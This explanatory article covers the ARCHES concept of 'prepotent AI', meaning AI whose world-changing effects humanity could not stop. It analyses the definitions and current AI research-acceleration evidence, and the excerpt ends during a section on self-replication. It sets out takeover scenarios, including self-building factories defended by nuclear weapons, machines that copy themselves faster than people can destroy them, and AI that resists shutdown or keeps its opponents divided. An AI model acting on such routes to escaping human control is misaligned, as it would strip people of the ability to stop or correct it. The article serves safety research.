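# Prepotent AI: transformative AI that humanity could not stop

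## What was the idea of prepotent AI meant to do?

Prepotent AI is hypothetical artificial intelligence whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of people could stop or reverse. Andrew Critch and David Krueger introduced the idea in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a research agenda of about a hundred pages published in 2020. Critch, a mathematician by training, was then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley. Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, had already helped write an agenda on training AI systems from human feedback.

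On his page for the report, Critch says he wanted to show how a wide range of AI research bears on "existential safety", meaning the survival of the human species, and to bring the concept of prepotence into use. The concept was meant to identify the kinds of AI that could threaten human survival, without tying the discussion to the AI methods popular at the time.

Critch's intended readers were the people who build AI. He explained why in a 2020 interview with Lucas Perry, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. He complained that computer scientists habitually described only the benefits of their work. That had begun to change. In 2018 a group within the Association for Computing Machinery urged reviewers to demand an account of harms as well, and by 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to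 supply one. Extinction remained harder to raise. Some researchers answered Critch that robots could not yet fold laundry. Others said that anything might happen, and still others assumed that machines would replace people and that nothing could be done about it. He thought that fewer than a tenth treated the danger as a problem to work on, though this was a rough impression drawn from people polite enough to discuss the matter with him.

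Critch and Krueger offer this audience 29 directions for technical research. They range from familiar topics, such as making a model's inner workings understandable, to more unusual ones, such as letting a committee that oversees a powerful AI system confer without the system observing it. Members who suspected a fault might otherwise hesitate to discuss a shutdown. Each direction comes with a motivating scenario, some existing work to build on, and a warning about side effects. For instance, a good model of human decision-making could help an AI system serve people, but it could also help the system manipulate them.

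ARCHES starts from the premises that AI could physically cause human extinction and that this could plausibly happen within a century, but it does not argue that catastrophe is likely. Critch, one of its two authors, told the Future of Life Institute that he left the probabilities out on purpose to avoid splitting his readers. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% can both use the agenda. He asked only that they "spend time inhabiting the hypothetical". The paper's claims about prepotent AI concern what would follow if somebody deployed it, so they are not evidence that disaster is probable.

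Critch also thought that earlier writers had left a gap. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) dealt with existential risk but offered no research programme. Several research programmes existed, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016), but someone could read them in full and still think existential risk was a ridiculous idea. Critch did not consider this a fault, since it helped them fit in with ordinary research. He wanted a document that discussed extinction throughout, and he needed terms precise enough for computer scientists to work with.

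### Extinction, and nothing wider

"Existential risk" is one of the terms that ARCHES narrows, using it to mean only human extinction. The phrase's usual meaning comes from the philosopher Bostrom (2002), whose *Existential Risks* defines it as the risk of an outcome that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. A worldwide tyranny that never ended would qualify under that definition, even if billions of people were alive under it. The narrower usage also shifts the subject slightly, from intelligent life to the human species. If machines flourished on an Earth without people, it would be debatable whether intelligent life had been annihilated, even though humans clearly had been.

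Critch's main reason, he told the Future of Life Institute, is that people agree far more readily on whether humans still exist than on which fates are as bad as extinction. He said computer scientists in particular are allergic to anything that seems vague. He also wanted people working to prevent a permanent totalitarian regime, or the creation of vast numbers of suffering machines, to be allies rather than quarrel over whether those outcomes deserve the label. He proposed "societal-scale risk" as a name for the broader group of risks.

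The idea has another advantage when many people with conflicting interests depend on many AI systems, because it is then hard to say what it would mean for AI to serve "human values". If some people are growing rich quickly while others grow poor, AI is serving some people's interests, and whether that is good enough is a political argument with no end in sight. Critch wanted that argument to take place. But one can ask whether AI caused human extinction without settling the argument first, and nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction.

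The same wish for plain terms explains "existential safety". Around 2015, researchers who feared extinction began to use "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. Critch reports hearing several of them say that navigation for self-driving cars was "not really AI safety", even though keeping cars from crashing is plainly a safety problem.

*Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a reader's digest on the forum LessWrong, calls extinction a clear boundary but "maybe overly restrictive", since it leaves out some very bad outcomes. Perry said in the interview that some futures may be worse than extinction, and that this boundary treats them as acceptable. Critch agreed that choosing it involved a value judgement, and said this was one of the things he disliked about the paper. Critch and Krueger also leave open whether humanity would count as extinct if only digital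 copies of human minds remained, because they suspect that the answer makes little difference to present research.

The concept of prepotence still covers some permanent losses of control that the narrow definition of existential risk leaves out. Extinction is the test for whether a prepotent AI is catastrophic, but an AI can be prepotent without causing it. An automated system that fed and housed everyone, and that nobody, including its makers, could ever end, would pose no existential risk as ARCHES defines it, but it could still be prepotent.

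### Why not begin with superintelligence?

Most earlier discussion of extinction from AI started from the idea of superintelligence. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people "in practically every field". He counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. He left open how anyone would build it. Critch and Krueger accept that the idea helps to show simply that AI could in principle be an existential risk, since a superintelligence seems physically possible and capable of threatening human survival. But they have two objections to starting from it.

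One problem with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is that it includes more than the danger requires. A system that surpassed every human engineer and factory but lacked wisdom and conversational skill would not meet the definition, which requires superiority in practically every field. It would still be dangerous if it could spread what it built across the planet faster than people could dismantle it. A researcher who watched only for superintelligence would have no category for such a system.

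The other objection concerns the argument that a superintelligence would be unstoppable. Bostrom relies here on what he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. A system that chooses whichever actions best serve its final goal will, for almost any goal, do better with more resources and worse if somebody switches it off. So it has reason to gather resources and resist interference, and if it can also outthink everyone, people will not be able to stop it. This reasoning is fairly compelling for something like a rational agent. But many programs that set prices, route freight and order parts for different owners share no final goal, and perhaps have none at all, so the argument does not apply to them. Critch and Krueger did not want their account of the danger to depend on an assumption that the next kind of AI might not satisfy.

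Critch and Krueger looked for what they call "minimum viable existential risks", the least capable AI that could still bring humanity to an end. Their motive was practical, as Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he did not want people to put off dealing with existential risk until superintelligence had arrived. CHAI, in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety"* (2020), likewise described prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to come earlier.

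Critch's page calls prepotence weaker even than human-level AI or AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full breadth of human mental ability). This is right in the sense that a prepotent system need not have all of a person's talents. But human-level AI need not be prepotent, since the owner of a single machine as able as one ordinary person could unplug it. Superintelligence and human-level AI are defined by what a system can do, whereas prepotence is defined by what happens to the world once the system is in use and whether anybody can undo it. The claim that prepotence would come before superintelligence is therefore a prediction, not a consequence of the definitions, though it is reasonable if some narrow ability is enough to put AI beyond human control.

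The fear is much older than either term, and Critch and Krueger cite two forerunners. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing supposed that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". That is close to the route through superintelligence, since the machines win by thinking better. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came nearer to prepotence in 1960. He described a factory with no intelligence of its own, programmed to make as many bottles as possible. It ruins its owner by filling his stock with bottles nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener worried that machinery could act so fast and irrevocably that people would lack the information to step in before it finished,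 and he advised anyone who sets such machinery going to be quite sure of the purpose they have put into it.

### Systems, and the people who delegate to them

Unstoppable AI need not be a mind with a goal, so Critch and Krueger define "AI system" broadly, as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. The units may cooperate or compete, and so may the people who made them. A single chess program counts as an AI system. So do all the self-driving cars in the world taken together, even though rival companies build them and no one is in charge of them all.

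The authors also speak of AI "technology", as distinct from individual AI systems. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that a system is like a strawberry on a piece of toast, which can be counted, while technology is like jam, which is spread all over in larger or smaller amounts. Both concepts are useful because a single system can so easily become a widespread technology. A developer may examine one system, judge correctly that it is no threat to civilisation, and release it, after which other people copy it, modify it and use it in ways the developer never examined.

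A collection like this need not have desires, so Critch and Krueger describe people as delegating to AI, meaning that they hand responsibility for a task to one or more AI systems. Saying that the AI assists people would grant it a point of view, and they prefer to leave the agency with the humans. They do not deny that talk of beliefs and desires may suit some AI systems, but they avoid resting their arguments on it. The choice also has a moral reason, because it keeps attention on the people who are accountable for what they have delegated.

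They sort cases of delegation by the number of human stakeholders, then the number of AI systems. "Single/single" means one human stakeholder, which may be a company or other institution that acts as a unit, and one AI system. "Multi/multi" means several of each, and "single/multi" and "multi/single" are the mixed cases. In every case they look at the same three human capacities: comprehension (understanding what a system will do), instruction (conveying what people want from it), and control (stopping it or taking the task back when the other two have failed). The 29 research directions are organized by these cases and capacities. Prepotence is a matter of control, since people facing a prepotent AI could no longer stop the change it was making to the world, though they might still influence its form.

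Critch gave the Future of Life Institute a commercial example, in which Microsoft pays OpenAI to have a language model summarise thousands of customers' emails, and Microsoft's developers use the summaries to decide what to fix. The customers are responsible for their requests, OpenAI for the summaries, and Microsoft for the fixes, but nobody is responsible for the overall result. No AI in this example has bad intentions, so looking for one would not reveal the problem, but tracing who delegated what to whom could at least show where responsibility ends.

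Defining prepotent AI without assuming it has goals makes it harder to explain why people couldn't stop it. A theorist who assumes an AI has goals can say that it would resist being stopped because resistance serves those goals. Critch and Krueger can't rely on this as a general explanation, so they must show separately, for each kind of system, what would prevent people from halting it.

### The word

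Merriam-Webster defines the rare adjective "prepotent" as "having exceptional power, authority, or influence", traces it to the Latin *praepotens*, and dates its first use to the fifteenth century. The word also has technical senses in genetics and psychology, which are not relevant here. Critch said that he chose it because it was uncommon but still a real word. He and Krueger prefer the noun "prepotence" to the more usual "prepotency", by analogy with "intelligence" and "omnipotence", and they stress the first syllable, whereas the dictionary stresses the second.

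The Italian and Spanish *prepotente* and the French *prépotent* are harsher than the English word and can mean arrogant, overbearing or despotic. Critch and Krueger say that these overtones are consistent with their usage but more specific than they intend. Unlike a despot, a prepotent AI system need not have a will or abuse authority. Another dictionary sense, the comparative "exceeding others in power", is closer to their purpose. They define prepotence "relative to humanity", so whether an AI is prepotent depends on what people can do about it as well as on the machine.

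## When does an AI system count as prepotent?

An AI system or technology counts as prepotent if its deployment would change humanity's habitat in a way that meets two conditions. The impact condition is that the effects would be what Critch and Krueger call "at least as significant as humanity's transformation of the Earth thus far". The unstoppability condition is that "no concurrently existing collective of humans" could reverse or stop the change, even if all its members suddenly agreed that it should end. Merely altering the change does not count as stopping it.

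Critch and Krueger give the definition only in words. Some of its consequences are easier to see in symbols, though the notation below is not theirs. Let D be the deployment of an AI system, T the change to the Earth that D would cause, H all the change humanity has made so far, and G any group of people living at the time. Let Can(G, T) mean that G could stop or reverse T if all its members agreed. The system is prepotent if and only if both of these hold:

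Impact: D □→ size(T) ≥ size(H)

Unstoppability: D □→ ¬∃G Can(G, T)

The arrow □→ means "if this happened, that would follow", and ¬∃G means "there is no group G such that". Logic's ordinary "if … then" counts as true whenever its first part is false, so using it here would make every chess program that was never released prepotent.

Because the conditions are hypothetical, a system could be prepotent while it was still on a laboratory's computers and had changed nothing. It could also be prepotent under one deployment and not under another. The same software might be harmless on a single machine with no network connection but unstoppable if it ran mines and power stations on every continent. A claim that a system is prepotent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where people would deploy the system and what equipment it would control. Critch and Krueger write as if there were only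 one way to deploy a given system.

A system is not prepotent if any one group could stop it. For example, a system that a single company could switch off fails the unstoppability condition, even if the company would never do so and no one else could.

Because prepotence depends on humanity's ability to stop a system, a deployed system can become prepotent without changing. Critch and Krueger consider a conflict between people that destroys the resources or cooperation they would have needed to control an AI system, leaving nobody able to stop it. A system could also become no longer prepotent if people invented better tools for stopping it.

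Automated factories spreading across every continent would still be prepotent if people could divert them from farmland to desert but could not halt their growth. But a large enough alteration is hard to distinguish from a stop. If people could slow the factories to a thousandth of their speed, or send them all to the Moon, it would be odd to say that the factories were still transforming the Earth. One natural way to draw the line is to use the impact condition, and count a change as stopped if what remains of it is smaller than the change humanity has made.

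### As much change as humanity has made

Critch and Krueger say that the impact condition roughly corresponds to an older idea, transformative AI, which came from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or more significant. He also gave a more detailed definition, which AI could satisfy in any of three ways:

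- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that became the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of the world's wages.
- It could itself be the main driver, for instance as a technology for surveillance or an autonomous weapon.

An AI system could have the abilities in the first two descriptions without anyone using them to change the world. Karnofsky acknowledges that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. Prepotence is closer to his rough definition, since both concern a system's effects.

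The match is still imperfect, because Karnofsky compares AI with the agricultural *or* the industrial revolution, whereas Critch and Krueger compare it with everything humanity has done to the Earth, *including* both revolutions. An unstoppable AI whose effects only equalled those of the industrial revolution would be transformative but not prepotent, because it would fall short of the impact condition as they wrote it. Yet Critch and Krueger also describe prepotent AI simply as transformative AI that humanity cannot stop. Critch used this looser sense when he told the Future of Life Institute to imagine something that changes the world as those revolutions did. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a blog post about the interview, also equates the impact condition with transformative AI. The looser sense seems closer to Critch and Krueger's purpose,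 because their later arguments require only a global change that people cannot stop.

Transformative AI also differs from prepotent AI in what has to change. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser illustrates the scale of transformative change with six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The industrial revolution altered them far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did. Critch and Krueger's condition instead concerns changes to the Earth. An AI that cured most diseases could be enormously transformative by Muehlhauser's measures and still have little effect on the Earth's land, sea and air.

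Critch and Krueger give no unit for this effect, and published figures on human impact suggest that one would be hard to choose. Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* that the mass of human-made objects came to equal that of all living things, about 1.1 trillion tonnes, in 2020, give or take six years. They also estimated that human-made mass had been doubling roughly every 20 years. By this measure, an AI system deployed in 2020 would have met the impact condition if it went on to build about 1.1 trillion tonnes of machinery and structures.

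But because of the words "thus far", that threshold rises over time. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *The anthropocene is upon us*, human-made mass equalled about 3% of living mass at the start of the twentieth century, and it will pass two trillion tonnes by 2040 if the trend continues. An AI project large enough to qualify in 2020 might be too small 20 years later. By then, people may also use AI to run much of their own construction, and somebody would have to decide whether to count the results toward humanity's total or the AI's.

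Measuring impact by weight also leaves out a great deal. Elhacham and colleagues counted only solid, inanimate objects still in use, so their main figure excludes waste and anything people have destroyed. According to Scientific American's account of the work, the mass of the world's plants has fallen by about half since farming began some 12,000 years ago. An AI that poisoned the oceans with a small quantity of some chemical would barely change a total measured in tonnes.

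The area of land that people have altered would be another candidate, but that area depends on how strong an alteration has to be to count. *Functional saturation of Earth's habitable domains* reports that people had strongly modified 14.6% of the world's land by 2015, while about 75% is under measurable human pressure. *The Human Impact on All Soil-Forming Factors during the Anthropocene* gives a figure in between, with crops and pasture covering about a third of ice-free land in 2000. So an AI might have to alter a seventh, a third or three-quarters of the land.

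Other measures are rates. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* multiplies the mass of things by the distance they travel. By this measure, passenger vehicles account for about 40,000 billion tonne-kilometres a year, similar to the movement of all life on Earth, and sea freight accounts for over 100,000 billion. An AI that ran a merchant fleet of this size for a year would match humanity's current rate without changing the planet much. Critch and Krueger's wording suggests that cumulative changes matter more.

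The database *Anthroponumbers.org* sorts human impacts into five categories: land, water, energy, plants and animals, and the atmosphere together with chemical cycles. A full measure of an AI's impact would have to cover all five and weigh them against one another, since an AI might affect the atmosphere more than humanity does but barely affect the land. No physical quantity can determine those weights, so whether an AI meets the impact condition is a judgement of significance. That judgement will be easy if the AI remakes every continent, but very hard if its impact is near the threshold.

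### Wanting to stop and managing to

The unstoppability condition assumes that everyone in a group agrees to end the change, but it is unclear how much coordination that agreement includes. They might only share a wish to end it, and would still have to divide up the work and trust each other to do it. Or they might have already solved those problems and be acting together.

Carbon emissions show why this matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are a hundred countries, and that burning fuel brings each country a benefit of 1 but does 0.03 of damage to every country, including itself. If they all burn fuel, each gains 1 and loses 3, ending up at −2. If they all stop, each ends up at 0, so every government wants the burning to end. But a government that stops alone gives up its benefit of 1 and avoids only 0.03 of the damage, which leaves it at −2.97. The burning therefore continues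 unless the countries act together.

In discussing climate change, Critch told the Future of Life Institute that if every human agreed now to stop, "we would succeed". He seems to have joint action in mind, and by that standard a trap that people would escape by acting together does not count as prepotence. Yet he also counts as prepotent an AI so persuasive that its opponents can never stay united, even though they all want it to stop. We can reconcile the two remarks by assuming that agreement removes conflicts of interest among people but not obstacles that the AI system creates.

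A practical reason to exclude traps like carbon emissions is that a treaty might solve them without any new technology. Fining countries for burning fuel, for example, would change what each government stood to gain. A treaty would not help against an AI system that all the signatories together could not stop.

A trap may still lead to prepotence if people stay in it too long. Critch and Krueger compare countries that keep emitting carbon with AI developers who each follow their own incentives and ignore the combined effect of what they release. They warn that the world could accumulate "AI pollution". The developers could at first end the danger by agreeing to hold back, but their systems might together become impossible to stop, even by agreement.

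People who agree to stop an AI system have the will to do so, but they also need the knowledge and resources. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, call a social change "practically irreversible" if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. Critch and Krueger assume for the sake of argument that people have the will, but presumably not that they have the knowledge or resources. Suppose that a flaw in an AI system's code would let anyone shut it down, but nobody has found the flaw. People are then unable to stop the system in the same sense that someone without the combination is unable to open a safe. If someone found the flaw, the system would no longer be prepotent, even though its code had not changed.

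People may also need working institutions to stop an AI system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats human agency as a practical ability, exercised through institutions, to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. If people had let the necessary agencies and engineering skills disappear, then even after agreeing to stop a complex system, they would have to rebuild both first, and they might not have time.

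### How late, and at what cost?

Critch and Krueger set no deadline for stopping an AI system. Suppose that an automated industry would match humanity's transformation of the Earth in 30 years. If people could shut it down in five years, it would clearly be stoppable. If a shutdown would take 40 years, they could end the industry's growth only after it had transformed the planet. Under a literal reading of the definition, this industry might still count as stoppable, because a prepotent AI is one whose effects people can neither stop *nor* reverse. The definition would serve Critch and Krueger's purpose better if a system counted as stoppable only when people could stop the change before it reached the scale of the impact condition.

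An AI system can count as stoppable even if people could not undo all the damage it did. *The Need for Better Terminology* describes a prepotent AI's changes as irreversible, but people can sometimes stop a change that they cannot reverse. For example, they cannot bring back a species that died out when they cleared a forest, but they can stop clearing forests. Almost any change on the scale of the industrial revolution would destroy something that nobody could restore, so if irreversible damage were enough, nearly all transformative AI would be prepotent.

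Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone come close to this result. They propose three levels of transformative AI, with effects comparable to those of nuclear weapons on warfare, electricity on society, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Their definition requires practically irreversible change at every level. Critch and Krueger use the term "transformative AI" differently. They allow that people might be able to reverse what a transformative AI does, and their distinction between transformative and prepotent AI depends on this.

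It is also unclear how great the losses from stopping an AI system can be before the system counts as unstoppable. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count a change as irreversible if reversing it would be impossible or extremely costly. Critch's standard is stricter. He thinks humanity could probably give up electricity, though with great difficulty, so on his view something can be very hard to stop without being unstoppable. But there must be some limit. If the only way to stop an AI system were a nuclear war that killed everyone, people could literally stop it, but that ability would be worthless. Critch and Krueger write that people should keep "safe and legitimate means" of intervening as AI approaches prepotence, but they do not make safety or legitimacy part of the definition. Anyone who calls a real system prepotent would therefore have to specify what losses they regard as compatible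 with being able to stop it.

It is also unclear how long the inability has to last. The phrase "concurrently existing" most naturally refers to people alive while the change is under way. But Critch and Krueger later say that after the deployment of a prepotent AI, humanity has "no further ability" to stop or reverse its impact, which sounds permanent. If nobody could stop some machinery for two centuries, until later generations learned how to disable it, the definition suggests that it was prepotent during that time, whereas the later passage suggests that it never was.

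### A solar-panel seller and a self-building factory

Critch describes an AI that is transformative but not prepotent. It sells solar panels door to door, so cheaply that they cover everyone's roofs and people hardly need fossil fuels any more. States then depend less on one another for energy, which changes the relations between them. This may be less change than humanity has made in total, but Critch considers it large enough to call transformative. The AI is not prepotent because people could stop it by agreeing not to answer the door.

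Households might have to act together to end the panel sales. A household could dislike the panels' effect on world politics and still buy them, since its own purchase would save money and barely affect other countries. The sales could therefore continue even if households wanted them to end, as happens with carbon emissions. If they jointly refused to buy, the sales would stop immediately, because this AI can't put panels on a roof without the owner's consent.

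Once the coal mines and refineries had closed, people would need years to reopen or replace them and return to the old energy system, even if the AI was no more capable than before. But they could still prevent further spread by refusing new panels, so the AI would not have become prepotent.

The example also shows that whether an AI is transformative can depend on what people choose to do. If every household would refuse the panels in the first week, deploying the AI would transform nothing. The AI is both transformative and stoppable only if people could stop it but would not do so before it had changed a great deal.

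Critch's example of an AI that meets both conditions is a small factory that can make more factories. The factories do their own mining and research, and they invent materials for building more robots. If they started with a million tonnes of equipment in 2020 and this mass doubled every year, they would weigh about a trillion tonnes after 20 years, almost as much as everything people had built by 2020. If the mass of human-made things kept doubling every 20 years, the factories would outweigh them after about 21 years. The factories' starting mass and growth rate are invented, but they illustrate how quickly such a process could meet the impact condition.

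The factories need no customers, human labour or suppliers, so people could not stop their growth by refusing to buy anything, work or sell ore. But people could still bomb the factories, so Critch imagines that they build defences, including nuclear weapons aimed at people. If those defences would defeat every attack that humanity could make, and people had no other way of halting production, the factories would be prepotent. A single remaining dependence could mean that they were not. For example, if each new factory needed a computer chip that only a human-run plant could make, people could stop the growth by closing the plant.

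### The order of events

Critch and Krueger treat prepotent AI as a subset of transformative AI, and unsurvivable AI as a subset of prepotent AI. Deploying an unsurvivable AI would make it impossible for the human species to survive. The solar-panel seller is transformative but not prepotent. The self-building factories are prepotent, and whether they are also unsurvivable depends on how they affect the conditions people need to live.

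According to Critch and Krueger, any unsurvivable AI is also prepotent. Such an AI must be unstoppable, since people who could stop or reverse the danger in time could survive. Whether it must also meet the impact condition depends on how one measures impact. Suppose an AI system released a disease that killed everyone, and then did nothing else. Cities would remain standing for a while, and forests would slowly return to the fields. Measured in tonnes of material or hectares of land, the AI might have changed the Earth much less than humanity had. The claim holds only if human extinction counts as a change at least as significant as everything people have done to the planet. Most people would probably accept that, but it makes the condition even less like a physical measurement.

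They also leave open what it means for a system to "bring about" an outcome. If an AI system builds another that makes the Earth unlivable, it is unclear whether the first system brought this about. The same question arises for prepotence, because an AI that could not transform the world itself might build one that could.

Because each category lies inside the last, Critch and Krueger can put three moments in order. They call them deployment events. A transformative deployment event happens when somebody releases a transformative AI technology, or when a technology already in use becomes transformative. They define prepotent and unsurvivable deployment events in the same way. In symbols:

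T(transformative) ≤ T(prepotent) ≤ T(unsurvivable)

A major change will follow the transformative event, but people may still be able to stop or reverse it. After the prepotent event, they can at most influence the direction of the change, and after the unsurvivable event, they cannot prevent human extinction. All three events happen at once if somebody releases an AI that is already unsurvivable.

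The events can also happen at different times. In one of Critch and Krueger's scenarios, a group deploys a powerful AI system to manage an online platform for developing machine-learning software. The system lacks a key cognitive ability, so it is not prepotent. Another group then publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and the system finds the algorithm and uses it to become prepotent. A prepotent deployment event has then occurred, even though neither group released a prepotent AI.

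People might not notice these events when they happen, because each one is a change in what people can still prevent, and the effects may come later. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that an AI technology would become unsurvivable in 2085 if humanity was doomed from that year on, even if people were still alive. The self-building factories could become prepotent long before they had changed much of the Earth. If their defences became too strong to defeat after five years, the factories would then weigh 32 million tonnes, less than a thirty-thousandth of the mass of everything people had built.

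## Which abilities could make an AI system unstoppable?

Critch and Krueger think that prepotent AI is probably physically possible. Evolution did not optimize humans for control over their surroundings, so it would be surprising if they had as much control as anything could. Critch and Krueger name three abilities that might make an AI system prepotent: technological autonomy, fast replication and social acumen. They do not claim that the list is complete.

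Each ability matters only if some series of steps leads from it to a change that people can't halt.

### Outdoing the world's scientists and engineers

Critch and Krueger call an AI system technologically autonomous if it can outperform the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new and independent research. A system as good as one excellent chemist would fall far short of this standard. But they count a collection of programs as an AI system, so millions of expert-level programs working together might meet the standard even if none did alone.

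A technologically autonomous system could lead to prepotence by building another system that people could not stop. It would do this only "if so directed by whatever decision process determines its priorities", which might be a company's management, a government or the system's own programming. People might still be able to switch off the first system, but that would not stop the second once it was running.

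The system could also become prepotent itself by expanding its scientific and industrial activity until people could no longer contend with it. Critch and Krueger compare this to how the spread of human industry affects other animals. People did not have to outwit deer to build motorways through forests, and the deer could not stop them. Critch's self-building factories are an example of this route, which requires independent supplies as well as good research.

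Nobody has tested an AI system against all the world's scientists. The closest evidence concerns software, including the software of AI itself. One common measure, developed by the research organisation METR, is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, applies this measure to cybersecurity. The horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months or faster. On general software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

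Models have improved a great deal since then. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to improve a program's score on a fixed measure. The models still often failed at complicated debugging.

A model with a 40-hour time horizon is not equivalent to an employee who works for a week. Test designers favour tasks with clear goals and checkable results, whereas a researcher spends much of the week deciding what is worth doing. The times that humans take to complete the tasks may also be estimates, as they were for the Institute's cybersecurity tasks. A model that succeeds half the time may be of little use for a project with a hundred steps, unless it can detect and correct its own failures. Cunningham and colleagues accept that both time horizons and the main alternative,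 the Epoch Capabilities Index, are flawed measures of ability. The index combines results from many tests into one score.

AI companies have published some figures on how much their models contribute to research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

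These figures leave little doubt that AI does a growing share of the work, but they do not measure discoveries. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, and a hundredfold increase may have started from almost nothing. Productivity would be a better measure, but most estimates come from the workers themselves. Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People can badly misjudge their own productivity. An earlier study by Joel Becker and colleagues (2025) found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive.

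### Would faster AI research feed on itself?

If better AI speeds up AI research, the research will produce still better AI, and progress might accelerate until a technologically autonomous system appeared. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that this does not follow, since each discovery may make the next one harder. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added any more researchers or computers. In a simple version of their model, this happens if

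r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power a model needs to reach a given ability) divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. They put c, which measures how strongly a model's abilities respond to better algorithms, at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency would add about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. The term e is the proportion by which one more point on the index increases research effort. With r and c at these values, e must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

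To estimate e, they take at face value the claim by Anthropic's researchers that their productivity rose fourfold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. The product r × e × c is then about 0.6, so progress would slow if people stopped adding researchers and computers. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over those 16 points.

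The true value of e may have been lower still, because research requires more than engineers' labour. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think that the return has been rising, so the latest points may be worth more than the earlier ones. The calculation also leaves out the revenue that better models earn, which pays for more computers and could strengthen the loop. Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration "very rough" and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

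They also describe several ways the loop could weaken. AI might carry out experiments well but choose them badly, or research might run short of good data or of computing power for experiments. AI might also improve only part of the process. If training a model requires two procedures that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. Progress would then spurt until the other procedure became the main expense.

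*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number" that compares how strongly AI improvements feed further improvement with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, much as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. Observers can't tell whether the number is above 1 just by watching how fast AI improves. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, for instance because companies are buying more computers, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

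Technological autonomy does not require this loop, since ordinary progress, with people adding money and chips each year, might eventually produce it. A strong loop would not guarantee it either, because the loop might speed up only work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they note that a narrow system might discover methods that make AI better at everything else.

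Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without help. Such a system might still be worse than human engineers at building a mine or a chemical plant. The published evidence is strongest for software research and much weaker for the physical work that Critch's factories would require.

### Copying faster than people can respond

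According to Critch and Krueger, an AI system would be prepotent if it could copy itself and consume the Earth's physical resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene. They compare it to a virus that takes apart a large animal's cells to make more viruses, killing the animal as a side effect. A virus has no intelligence, but it can kill even a highly intelligent animal if it overwhelms or gets around the immune system. Similarly, a self-copying machine could be unstoppable without understanding politics or writing good essays, if it were good at finding materials, making copies and surviving whatever people used against it.

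Whether people can stop a machine that copies itself depends on how fast it copies compared with how fast they can destroy the copies. Suppose one machine makes one copy of itself each day, and the copies do the same. If nobody interferes, there will be over a million machines after 20 days. If people destroy 60% of them each day, every 10 machines become 20 and then 8, so the population shrinks. If people destroy only 40%, every 10 become 12, and the population keeps growing until it runs out of materials or people find a better method. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a modest difference in speed could determine whether a system is stoppable. Timing matters too, because the same machine might be stoppable on its second day and unstoppable on its twentieth, when there are far more copies to find.

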